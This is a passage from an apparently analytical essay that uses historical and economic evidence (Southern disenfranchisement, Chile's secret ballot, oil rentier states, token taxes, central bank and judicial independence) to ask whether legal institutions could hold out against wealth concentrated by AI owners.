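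It could be hard to tell Davidson's outcome from Hadshar's by whether companies obeyed the law. In Davidson's version, for example, legislators could order the largest AI company to give up half its computers and expect it to comply. In Hadshar's, the parties would never nominate anyone who would propose such an order. The company would have a perfect record of obedience in both cases, and the difference would show only if the legislators in Davidson's version gave the order.

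## Do legal rights prevail over concentrated wealth? Evidence from votes and land

Some of the best evidence on whether legal rights can hold out against wealth comes from cases where poor people gained or lost the vote while rich landowners kept their property. Economists have studied such cases in the American South, Chile and the Indian state of Maharashtra. If landowners always offset the effect of the vote, as they do in the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, then giving people the vote or taking it away would not change schools, land prices or public spending.

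### What the vote was worth in the South

Black men in the South voted at high rates after the Civil War. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, puts turnout among eligible black men in 1876 at 75% in Louisiana and 78% in South Carolina. In 1868, 74 of South Carolina's 128 legislators were black. Republican officials taxed property to build public school systems, in some places from nothing.

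But the landowners kept their land. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a study of five Alabama counties by the historian Jonathan Wiener. Of 236 leading planter families in 1850, 110 were still in the elite in 1860 and 101 in 1870, so war and emancipation displaced few of them. In 1865 Alabama passed a vagrancy law and a law against "enticing" workers away from their employers, and Klan violence kept black workers on the plantations.

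Historians disagree about how much the vote still mattered by 1890. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that violence and fraud had already shut black people out of politics, and that the later poll taxes and literacy tests merely confirmed this. Acemoglu and Robinson give a similar account. As evidence on the other side, Naidu notes that federal officials kept prosecuting electoral fraud and violence into the 1890s, long after the troops had left, and that opponents of the ruling Democrats won between a third and a half of the vote for governor in the 1880s. Congress repealed the laws behind these prosecutions in 1894, which let Southern states restrict voting without federal interference.

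Naidu studied this question by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border between 1870 and 1920. Such counties tend to have similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but their states introduced poll taxes and literacy tests at different times. Each new law reduced turnout by 8 to 22%, depending on the type of election. It also reduced the number of teachers per child in black schools by 10 to 23%, with no significant effect on the ratio in white schools. The value of farmland per acre rose by about 3.5%, and the black population fell by about 4%. Naidu estimates from these changes that black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained 12%.

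Landowners could hardly have gained this much by abolishing a vote that they had already fully cancelled. The vote must still have been protecting black families to some extent, even after years of fraud and violence. This fits the versions of the model in which the elite cancels only part of the citizens' legal power. The right was valuable but not secure, because the elite then used its power to remove the legal right itself.

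The results for turnout and schools are more robust than those for land. When Naidu used all Southern counties instead of only border counties, the effect on land values was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance. The estimates of 12% and 15% also depend on a model that converts land prices and migration into gains and losses, so they are best read as approximate.

### The Voting Rights Act

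Seven of the eleven former Confederate states still had literacy tests for voters in 1965. Registrars used them to exclude black applicants, including some with law degrees. When a federal commission held hearings in Alabama in 1958, six of the 33 black people who complained had doctorates.

The Voting Rights Act banned these tests and allowed the president to send federal examiners to register voters directly. It also required many Southern states to get the Justice Department's approval before changing their election rules, which gave the department a veto. Congress had good reason to add this step, because states had responded by making their literacy tests harder when the Supreme Court struck down earlier devices, including the all-white primary in 1944.

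Cascio and Washington report in *Valuing the Vote* (2012) that black registration in the literacy-test states rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968. The increase was largest where exclusion had been most complete. In Mississippi, fewer than 8% of black people were registered just before the Voting Rights Act, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2012 summary of this research.

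Cascio and Washington then checked whether state funding shifted towards counties with larger black populations, where banning literacy tests had added more voters. State governments supplied nearly 40% of local government revenue in the South, and most of this money went to schools. Heavily black counties across the whole South were gaining funds during the civil rights era, so the researchers compared the shift in states where the tests were banned with the shift in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which had no literacy tests.

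They found that the ban raised state funding per person by 12.4% in the average county of a literacy-test state over about twenty years. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives 16.4%, apparently from a later version of the study. The yearly figures are noisy, and only the 1977 difference is statistically clear. Still, a 1% rise in turnout caused by the ban brought roughly 1% more state money.

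This shift of money was mostly the work of white politicians, since the South had no black governors in this period and few black state legislators. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, was courting black voters by the early 1970s. Because black people could now vote, he had reason to seek their support even if his private opinions had not changed.

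In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which states needed the Justice Department's approval, and the requirement has had little force since.

### Chile's ballot reform of 1958

Large estates in central Chile relied on *inquilinos*, workers who lived on the landlord's property under long-term and often hereditary arrangements. Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, explain why this gave landlords control over votes as well as labour. A landlord couldn't watch his workers all day, so he made a place on the estate worth more than what they could get elsewhere, and the threat of expulsion kept them working. He could use the same threat to make them vote as he wanted.

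Suppose, with invented numbers, that a place on the estate is worth 30 more per year to a worker than his next best job, and that voting against his beliefs is as bad for him as losing 5. He will vote as the landlord tells him if refusing means expulsion. A party buying his vote directly would have to pay him at least 5, so it is cheaper for the party to deal with the landlord, who can deliver many such votes at once.

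The threat worked only if landlords could find out how people voted, and before 1958 this was easy. Each party printed its own ballot papers, so a Socialist voter had to ask for the Socialist paper. Voters had to be literate, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names and went with them to the polls. In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot that listed every party. During the debate, a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that without the old law they would have only two or three senators.

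Baland and Robinson compared elections in 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 communes, the smallest administrative districts. The right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 16 percentage points in communes with relatively few *inquilinos* and by 30 points in communes with many. In 1957, the right's share was about 6 points higher in communes with 14 more *inquilinos* per 100 voters. By 1965 this link had disappeared. In the province of Colchagua, the right's share fell from 70% to under 23%.

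Many more people also registered to vote in these years, and a new Christian Democratic party appealed to rural voters. Baland and Robinson's results are also less precise when they allow each province its own trend. But a general swing away from the right wouldn't easily explain why the right lost most where landlords had controlled the most voters.

Land prices support the same conclusion. Baland and Robinson estimate that political control accounted for 25% of the value of land before the reform. A later version of their study, quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*, reports that prices fell by about 26% where the *inquilino* system was predominant. Buyers had apparently been paying for control over votes as well as for the land itself, though some of the fall could reflect fear of what freer rural voters would do to large estates.

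Landowners had lost their control of rural votes, but the secret ballot couldn't protect Chilean democracy from the army. Salvador Allende, the left's candidate, narrowly lost the presidential election of 1958 and won that of 1970. The army overthrew him in 1973.

### Free elections in Maharashtra

Landowners may keep their political power even after they can no longer force people to vote a certain way, though Chile's reform might suggest otherwise. In the Maharashtra villages that Acemoglu offers as a possible captured democracy, landowners hold back programmes for the poor despite free elections.

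Anderson, Francois and Kotwal (2015), in *Clientelism in Indian Villages*, attribute this to clientelism, in which people trade political support for private favours. Few people admit to such trades in a survey, so the researchers compared villages by how much land the dominant caste owned and how many people belonged to it. This indirect evidence is weaker than evidence from a sudden change in the law, since villages where one caste owns most of the land may differ in other ways.

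A landowner there can see whether the council runs a programme he dislikes, and if it does, he could withdraw his favours from the whole village without seeing anyone's ballot. If the system works this way, secrecy protects a voter from individual punishment but leaves the village dependent on the same few people.

A different legal rule seems to have helped in India, which reserves some elected positions for members of particular groups, such as disadvantaged castes. Anderson and Francois found that village government improved dramatically in Maharashtra under these reservations, though more in some places than others. Reservations restrict who may hold office, so a dominant family can't simply fill the post itself. Carvalho's proposal to choose some legislators by lot has a similar purpose.

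### Enforcement, secrecy and the elite's income

| Case | Who protected the right? | Could landowners control votes? | Did landowners still want cheap labour? | What did the right achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 1867–1877 | Northern troops | Partly, through violence | Yes | Black officeholders and schools, but no land reform |
| South, 1877 to the 1890s | Federal prosecutors | Partly, through violence and fraud | Yes | Some schooling and real opposition to the Democrats |
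| South after 1965 | Federal examiners and the Justice Department | Much less | Much less | More state money for black areas |
| Chile after 1958 | The Chilean state | No | Yes | Heavy losses for the landowners' parties |
| Maharashtra | The Indian state | Through favours, not force | Yes | Fair elections but little redistribution |

The South needed an outside enforcer because landowners controlled the local officials. A Mississippi sharecropper told a federal official in 1936 that the politician, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords. Without protection, even a party that wins elections may not last. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the Unión Patriótica, a new Colombian party that won 14 seats in the national legislature and 23 mayoralties in 1986. According to Amnesty International, more than 500 of its members had been murdered by 1988, most likely with help from people in the army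 and government.

Chile reformed its ballot without outside intervention. Baland and Robinson think the most likely reason is that President Carlos Ibáñez, a former dictator with a mixed coalition, wanted to disrupt the established parties, and that some of his allies hoped to win rural votes. One part of the political class thus gained by weakening another. The new ballot was also easier to enforce than the right to register in the South. A hostile registrar could turn voters away one at a time, but a Chilean landlord who wanted his old power back had to find out how thousands of people had voted in secret.

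The secret ballot doesn't always help the poor. Naidu treats it as another possible means of disenfranchisement in the South, probably because people who couldn't read had trouble using an official ballot. In his data it had no effect on turnout, but it was associated with fewer teachers in black schools.

The landowners' source of income changed before the Voting Rights Act. The mechanical cotton picker arrived in 1949, and within about ten years machines were picking half the crop in the main cotton states. Acemoglu also notes that the South's labour market was no longer isolated from the rest of the country. Landowners therefore had less reason to resist in 1965 than in 1890. That may have made the Act easier to enforce, but it doesn't explain Cascio and Washington's result, because machines also replaced cotton pickers in Arkansas and Texas, two states in their comparison group. In Chile,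 landowners lost control of votes while they still depended on resident workers. A change in the elite's source of income therefore seems helpful but not essential, and protection by someone the elite doesn't control seems more important.

### When the elite needs no workers

These landowners all needed the people they dominated, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to owners of AI systems. Workers could sometimes leave, and landowners would then lose their labour. In 1910, when most black people in North Carolina could no longer vote, the state's school superintendent warned that cutting their schools further would drive the best of them away and complicate "the labor problem". Some black schools survived partly because employers wanted families to stay. Under full automation, an owner would have no such reason to care whether people left.

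Losing the vote could then hurt people even more than it did in the South. In Naidu's model, wages rise as workers leave, which partly makes up for the public services the remaining workers lose. People who lived mainly on public payments would not get that benefit.

Full automation would also remove one source of the elite's power. Chilean landlords controlled votes by threatening to take away good jobs, and an owner with no employees can't make that threat. But whoever controlled people's basic income or their access to AI services might be able to make a similar threat. A secret ballot would still protect people's votes, but not protests, union work or other public activity, which Baland and Robinson say employers can punish even where voting is secret. AI surveillance could leave much less activity hidden.

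The Voting Rights Act study is the most encouraging of these for an automated economy, because the mechanism it describes, voting, doesn't depend on anyone's work. Machines had already reduced the need for black farm workers, yet state politicians sent more money to these workers' counties once they could vote. This supports the idea that elections can give politicians a reason to serve people whom employers no longer need. The argument of Kulveit and his coauthors is weakest on this point. The support is limited because most of these voters still had other jobs and paid taxes, and the landowners who opposed them were in decline.

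Owners of AI would probably be stronger opponents than Southern planters were. The planters were powerful at home, but their region was poor, and the federal government could overrule them whenever it chose. Owners of AI might be the richest people in the richest countries. They would also want to avoid taxes, and Naidu's evidence suggests that lower public spending was a main reason landowners gained from disenfranchisement.

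It is unclear who could protect voters from AI companies as the federal government once protected black Southerners. A national government might do so if a company dominated only one region. If a few companies had captured the national government, voters would have no higher authority within the country to appeal to. Even the federal government was unreliable. Republicans protected black voters partly because those voters supported them, and lost interest when other issues seemed more important. Black Southerners then waited about seventy years for effective protection to return.

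Foreign pressure has a mixed record at best. In Liberia, the descendants of freed American slaves made up at most 5% of the population but ran the country for over a century. After an opposition leader accused officials of allowing slavery, a League of Nations committee confirmed that officials had used the army to recruit forced labour. The government extended political representation to the rest of the country in 1944, but outsiders did not have enough power or interest to end the abuse they had exposed. Acemoglu and Robinson report that about a quarter of the workforce was still subject to forced labour in the early 1960s.

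Rivalry within the elite, as in Chile, seems a more realistic hope, since one faction might support rules that also protected ordinary people. The most useful rules would need little policing, as the secret ballot does, because the alliance behind them might not last. A basic income that no official could withhold from a particular person might also work, since nobody could use it to punish individual opponents. But whoever controlled the fund could still threaten to cut everyone's payments at once, much as a landowner in Maharashtra might withdraw his favours from an entire village.

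## Does a state that does not need its people's work stop answering to them?

Some governments already control a fund of this kind. Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and four other Arab states, and most of their citizens played no part in producing it. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because their governments live on rents, or income far above the cost of producing what they sell. They are the closest existing test of what AI income might do to a government, and researchers have argued about the results for more than twenty years.

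### Revenue without taxpayers

The theory starts from taxation. Historians have argued that people in early modern England and France began to demand representation when monarchs tried to raise their taxes. A ruler with oil money can leave people largely untaxed, which gives them less reason to ask how he spends it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, calls this the taxation effect. He adds that the ruler can use the money to buy loyalty with jobs and benefits, and to prevent the growth of business classes and civic groups that don't depend on the state. Oil money also pays for soldiers. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s helped the government train a special presidential guard.

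The taxation effect matters most for AI, and specialists on the Middle East disagree about it. Laurie Brand found that pressure for representation grew in Jordan in the 1980s after the country lost foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad. John Waterbury saw little evidence of the effect anywhere in the region. Heavy taxes had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but these had not turned into pressure for democracy.

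### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can help to remove whoever is in power, by voting or by revolt. AI that replaced human labour would take away the first reason. They use schools as an example. Many parents would still want a human teacher, but a government that collected nothing from the pupils' later earnings would have less reason to pay for one.

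Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about tax, within a wider argument about force and law. Drago and Laine add a reason to expect AI to do more damage than oil. Oil runs out, so oil states have some reason to develop their people's skills, whereas AI keeps improving. They also expect competition to discourage generosity, because a country that taxed AI to pay for a basic income might fall behind rivals that didn't. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

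Two cases described by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog complicate the argument that a state stops answering to its people when it does not need their work. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Neither government needed most of its people's work, yet Oman's built public services and Equatorial Guinea's barely tried. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

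A state that lives on rents may therefore treat its people well or badly, depending on how dangerous they are to it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to make people less dangerous, so they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Good treatment also differs from accountability. Omanis, for example, got much better public services but couldn't vote the sultan out.

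### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross tested the theory using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, scoring each government from 0 to 10 for how democratic it was. He asked whether countries whose oil exports were large relative to their economies had become less democratic five years later, after allowing for their income, religion, OECD membership and earlier score. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Angola or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little income.

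The harm was greater in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per head was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

His evidence for the taxation effect is weaker. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales did become more democratic, but controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect. Because his measure combines taxes on companies with taxes on people, it can't show whether a government that taxed three AI companies would behave like one that taxed thirty million workers.

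A more basic problem is that oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil, such as their colonial history. Researchers often deal with this by comparing each country only with itself over time. When Ross did so, his result for oil was no longer statistically significant.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. They judged that, of 53 countries that relied on resources, eight fitted the theory, 19 fitted its opposite and 26 showed no clear pattern.

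Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a few large international companies kept most of the rents from poorer countries' oil. Governments there then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

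Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo studied their 53 countries without a comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much more.

The effect after 1980 still appears when each country is compared only with itself, but its size depends heavily on when the new period is assumed to start. If it starts in 1980, about $2,600 of extra oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it starts in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross believe that the takeover of the industry caused the change, but say they can't prove it.

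Oil seems to have held back democracy much more when governments collected the profits than when private companies did. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, so AI is closer to oil before the 1970s. A government that nationalised AI, or taxed it very heavily, might create a rentier state while trying to protect its citizens from the companies.

#### What happens when the oil declines

The best recent evidence comes from countries whose oil production has passed its peak. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 of them, from ten years before the peak to twenty years after it. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the general trend among these oil producers. Afterwards the scores rose faster, and 15 years after the peak they were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale. The gain was about 13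 points for countries that peaked after 1980. For those that peaked earlier it was about 8 points, which could be due to chance.

Other changes fit the theory. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10% of GDP, protests for democracy were more common and elections were more competitive. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of oil states with other states, because a country's culture and colonial past don't change in the year its oil peaks. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that other events could have coincided with the peaks by chance, though they think this unlikely. Even after the peak, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

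#### Autocracies and democracies

Researchers still disagree about whether there is a general resource curse. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the apparent worldwide pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. According to *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, most studies measure oil output, exports or receipts, although the theory is about rents. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy worldwide, but the link varied considerably by region and type of institution.

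Scholars agree more that oil helps existing autocracies last. Ross (2015) called the evidence for this robust. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus on the resource curse as a whole but substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is much weaker. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that sudden resource income did not affect the political systems of democracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had no oil shock. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but not in countries that had been highly democratic before. If the same pattern held for the two leading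 AI powers, AI wealth would be more likely to prolong one-party rule in China than to end elections in the United States.

### How much Norway proves

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. The public fund that invests its oil money is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. People who think democratic institutions are durable can reasonably ask why a democracy with a large AI income should do worse.

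Part of the answer is that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry, points out that it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, a legal system that worked well and a press that watched the government. This considerably weakens the comparison for countries without such institutions, but hardly affects it for other long-established democracies, which would also have them when full automation arrived. However, Timor-Leste has built a democracy while poor and extremely dependent on oil.

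A bigger difference is that the Norwegian state could claim oil under the seabed that no private person owned, whereas AI companies already have shareholders. A legislature that wanted a similar fund would first have to prevail over rich owners. Norway largely avoided that conflict, so its experience is more useful for learning how to manage public wealth than how to acquire it.

The most serious difference is that most Norwegian adults still work, so their government has never been able to ignore them as taxpayers. If oil supplies about 30% of state revenue, about 70% comes from other sources, chiefly taxes on people's earnings and spending and on the firms that employ them.

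A formula from Korinek and Lockwood, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce, gives an idea of how far full automation would be from this. The most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. Suppose ε is 0.5. The maximum is then about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, but less than 10% when capital receives 90%. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that most of its people don't produce. It can't show what would happen if nearly all of the government's income were like that.

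### Where AI differs from oil

Even the richest oil states need officials, engineers and police, and their soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did all these jobs, a government could depend on its citizens less than any oil monarchy does today, so the record of oil states probably understates the danger. The hopeful result from the 36 countries past their peak may not apply to AI, because those governments changed after their oil income started to shrink, and AI income might never shrink.

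AI could be less dangerous than oil because more owners share the income. An oil field lies in one place, where one government can control it, while AI income passes through chip makers, electricity companies, data centres, model developers and the businesses that use the models, whose owners could resist a ruler. But these owners may still be few, since share ownership is already very concentrated. A government that depended on a thousand rich families would have a broader base than one that depended on a single royal family, but it would still leave out nearly everyone.

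Many countries might get no AI rents. Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model and note that inequality within a country is the same whether AI income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. A country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI would lose its taxes on work without gaining a new source of revenue, so it would not become a rentier state.

### Token taxes

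Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that such a country could collect. AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. A token tax adds a percentage to the bill, so at 10% the government gets 10 cents for every dollar of tokens sold. Argentina would receive the tax on its residents' tokens even if the data centre were in Texas. The tax would apply only to final use, not to AI that one business sells to another, and only to AI companies with revenue above a threshold.

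An AI company could cheat by reporting too few tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the count against its own records. If that failed, the tax office could charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea Irwin and colleagues borrow from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so for now governments would need the third. Companies would probably resist it to protect their secrets.

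A firm could also avoid the tax by running an open model on its own computers, unless governments found a way to track advanced chips. Some companies, such as Google, both develop models and run the data centres, so they would be checking their own bills. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and it might do the same over this tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries, such as the European Union, could resist such threats better than one country could.

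They want governments to pass the tax early, before governments lose all incentive to look after their citizens. But they also suggest that it could take effect only when AI profits or growth become transformative, to avoid discouraging innovation. These aims conflict, because a tax that began so late would first cost the owners serious money when they were richest and best able to get it repealed. Starting with a low tax now would at least give the government trained auditors, reliable records and some practice in collecting it.

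Even a well-enforced token tax might do little for accountability. It would replace lost revenue, but the government would still not need anyone's work. The government would have some reason to make sure people could afford AI services, but that is a weak substitute for needing their work. In the extreme case that *The Intelligence Curse* describes, companies trade mainly with one another, so the tax's exemption for sales between businesses would cover most of the economy. Irwin and colleagues design the tax for an earlier stage, when people earn much less from work but are still the main consumers.

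### Public stakes in AI capital

The other main proposal, which Growiec and colleagues favour, is to spread ownership of AI capital or the income from it. Whether the state or the citizens hold the shares matters for accountability.

A state fund like Norway's would give the government a large income of its own, which, according to rentier theory, tends to make a government less accountable to its people. If citizens instead owned the shares themselves and the government relied on taxing the dividends, it would again have millions of taxpayers, who might demand a say in how it spent their money. But they would have less leverage than workers, who can refuse to work. Shareholders receive dividends whether or not they cooperate, and the company can deduct the tax before paying the dividend.

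Someone would also have to defend these arrangements after citizens had lost their economic leverage. Individual shares have the advantage, as Autor and Thompson pointed out, that a government would have to take them away rather than just stop a payment. Taking shares from millions of people would require the government to alter company registers and win or ignore many lawsuits, so the protection would last only while judges were willing to rule against the government.

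## Is the legal independence of courts and central banks real in practice?

A judge who rules against the government needs some assurance that it can't dismiss her or cut her pay in return. Central bankers need similar protection to raise interest rates before an election. Most countries' laws grant both groups some independence, and researchers have tried to find out how often governments respect it.

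### Measuring independence on paper and in practice

Researchers measure legal independence by scoring the text of statutes and constitutions. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) did this for central banks in 72 countries over four decades. Its legal index combines 16 features of the law. Limits on lending to the government make up half of the score, and rules on appointing and dismissing the governor make up a fifth. The rest depends on who makes monetary policy and what goals the law sets.

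Scoring a law takes judgement, and experts often disagree. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) cites a comparison of this index with a rival one for 17 countries. The two indices differed for nearly 60% of the countries on whether the central bank could legally buy debt directly from the government.

To measure de facto independence, Cukierman and his coauthors counted how often central bank governors left office and had specialists in 23 countries fill in a questionnaire. If a country replaces its governor every year, the governor probably has little freedom. But low turnover is ambiguous, because a governor may keep the job for a decade either by being protected from politicians or by always doing what politicians want.

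The two measures gave different results in rich and developing countries. In rich countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation, and turnover had no clear link with it. In developing countries, the legal index had no link with inflation, but high turnover went with high inflation. A natural explanation is that governments in rich countries mostly followed their central bank laws, so the wording of those laws mattered.

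Even in rich countries, the legal independence of central banks may not have caused the low inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, critics object that a desire for economic stability may lead a country to make its central bank independent. Studies with later data have also not found the same correlations.

### Where new central bank laws lowered inflation

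Acemoglu, Robinson and colleagues compared each country before and after a major reform that gave its central bank more independence. They studied 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, 40 of which had such a reform. They used a model to explain why they expected the effect to depend on how much other institutions already constrained politicians.

In the model, a lobby gains from inflation, perhaps because its members get cheap credit, while citizens lose. A politician chooses the level of inflation and can take money from the lobby. He puts a weight of λ on citizens' welfare and 1 − λ on the money, so λ is high where elections and other checks constrain him. Each unit of inflation costs citizens c. After a reform it also costs the politician ρ, because he has to get around the central bank law. To obtain inflation of π, the lobby must pay him at least

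payment = π(λc + ρ)/(1 − λ)

Suppose the lobby's benefit is aπ − π²/2, so that each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. It buys inflation until another unit is worth no more than its price, which gives

π = a − (λc + ρ)/(1 − λ)

or zero if this is negative. The table uses invented values: a is 10, c is 2, and the reform raises ρ from 0 to 1.

| Weight on citizens (λ) | Inflation before reform | Inflation after reform | Fall |
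|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reform has no effect where politicians are already well constrained, because there is no inflation to remove. Where they are unconstrained, the lobby just pays a little more. The effect is largest between these extremes. The model probably overstates the effect of reform in the top row, because it assumes that every politician faces the same penalty for breaking the law. A dictator who can ignore the central bank law would face a penalty much smaller than 1.

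The data broadly fit this pattern. In the countries with moderate constraints on the executive, mostly in Asia and Latin America, inflation fell after reform. One estimate, for countries that reformed, is a fall of about 24 percentage points at the sample's average inflation rate of 58%. A few hyperinflations pull that average far above the median of 8%, so the fall in a typical country was smaller. Countries with strong constraints showed no effect. In Britain, for example, inflation was already low before the Bank of England became independent.

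The result for countries with weak constraints, of which there were only eight, is less certain. Most estimates show no effect, but some show a fall, and the researchers often could not rule out the same effect as in the middle group. The best example of failure, Zimbabwe, isn't in the data because the study left out Africa. After pressure from the International Monetary Fund, Zimbabwe passed a law in 1995 that gave its central bank more autonomy and made low inflation the bank's only goal. President Robert Mugabe later turned to hyperinflation when he ran out of other ways to reward the army and his key supporters.

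Acemoglu and his coauthors describe their results as correlations, because governments often reformed the central bank as part of a wider effort against inflation. In Chile, Bolivia and Greece, inflation had started to fall before the reform. But an earlier decline does not seem to explain the result for the middle group as a whole.

### The seesaw effect

A politician who can no longer use the central bank to reward supporters may find another way to do so. Acemoglu and his coauthors call this the seesaw effect. In their model, the lobby at first asks only for inflation, the favour it values most. When reform makes inflation too expensive, the lobby buys a different favour that is worth less to it and may do citizens more harm per unit. A reform that works as intended can therefore leave both the lobby and citizens worse off.

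Two Colombian presidents needed to buy support, one before the country's central bank became independent and one after. Misael Pastrana, who took office after a disputed election in 1970, directed the bank to give easy credit to favoured firms, and inflation accelerated. Ernesto Samper needed support after it emerged in the mid-1990s that he had received large sums from the Cali drug cartel. The bank was independent by then, so he raised public-sector wages and military spending instead, and the bank largely offset the effect on inflation.

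In the countries with moderate constraints, government spending rose by slightly over 1% of GDP immediately after reform. This result is less robust than the one for inflation, and it is hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish extra spending on schools from extra spending on a president's friends. But the argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If the people who wanted inflation keep their political power, there is little reason to expect them to give up when one law changes.

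More recent work has looked at political pressure that doesn't change the law. Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, collected records of personal contacts between presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates in the early 1970s to identify which contacts reflected political pressure. He found that such pressure raised prices strongly and persistently without making the economy grow faster. Nixon didn't need to dismiss anyone, so neither the legal index nor the turnover of governors would have revealed this pressure.

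### Judges without force or money

Courts have even fewer means than central banks do. In Federalist 78 (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that the judiciary would be the weakest branch under the proposed US Constitution. The executive would command the army and the legislature would control the money, while judges would have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". To protect judges, he wanted them to keep their posts as long as they behaved well. In the next essay he added that power over a man's subsistence amounts to power over his will, so legislators should not be able to cut a judge's pay. The same reasoning applies to citizens who live on a basic income.

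Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, tested whether six constitutional protections are associated with independent courts in practice: a statement that courts are independent, long tenure, selection procedures that involve more than one body, difficult removal procedures, limited grounds for removal, and protected salaries. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and they worked in combination, plausibly because each is easy to get around without the other. A president who alone appoints judges can choose loyal ones, who then benefit from being hard to remove. If several bodies choose the judges but the president can dismiss them, he can get rid of the ones he dislikes.

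Even good legal rules are a poor guide to how independent courts are in practice. *Judicial Independence in the EU* (Gutmann and Voigt, 2020) found that many formal protections were associated with lower perceived independence among European Union countries. The protections probably didn't cause the distrust. Countries where people trust judges may have less need to write detailed safeguards, much as countries that dislike inflation may be the ones that create independent central banks.

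#### Who makes governments comply

Researchers also measure whether governments obey rulings, but judges can make a government look more compliant by avoiding orders it would ignore. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the US Supreme Court found that the administration had wrongly withheld a man's commission as a judge. But it ruled that it had no jurisdiction to order delivery, so President Jefferson had no order to disobey.

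Georg Vanberg, in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), argues that courts depend on voters to punish governments that disobey them, so a government obeys a court mainly when voters support the court and can tell whether the government has complied. A ruling that strikes down a well-known law meets both conditions more easily than one about a technical tax rule.

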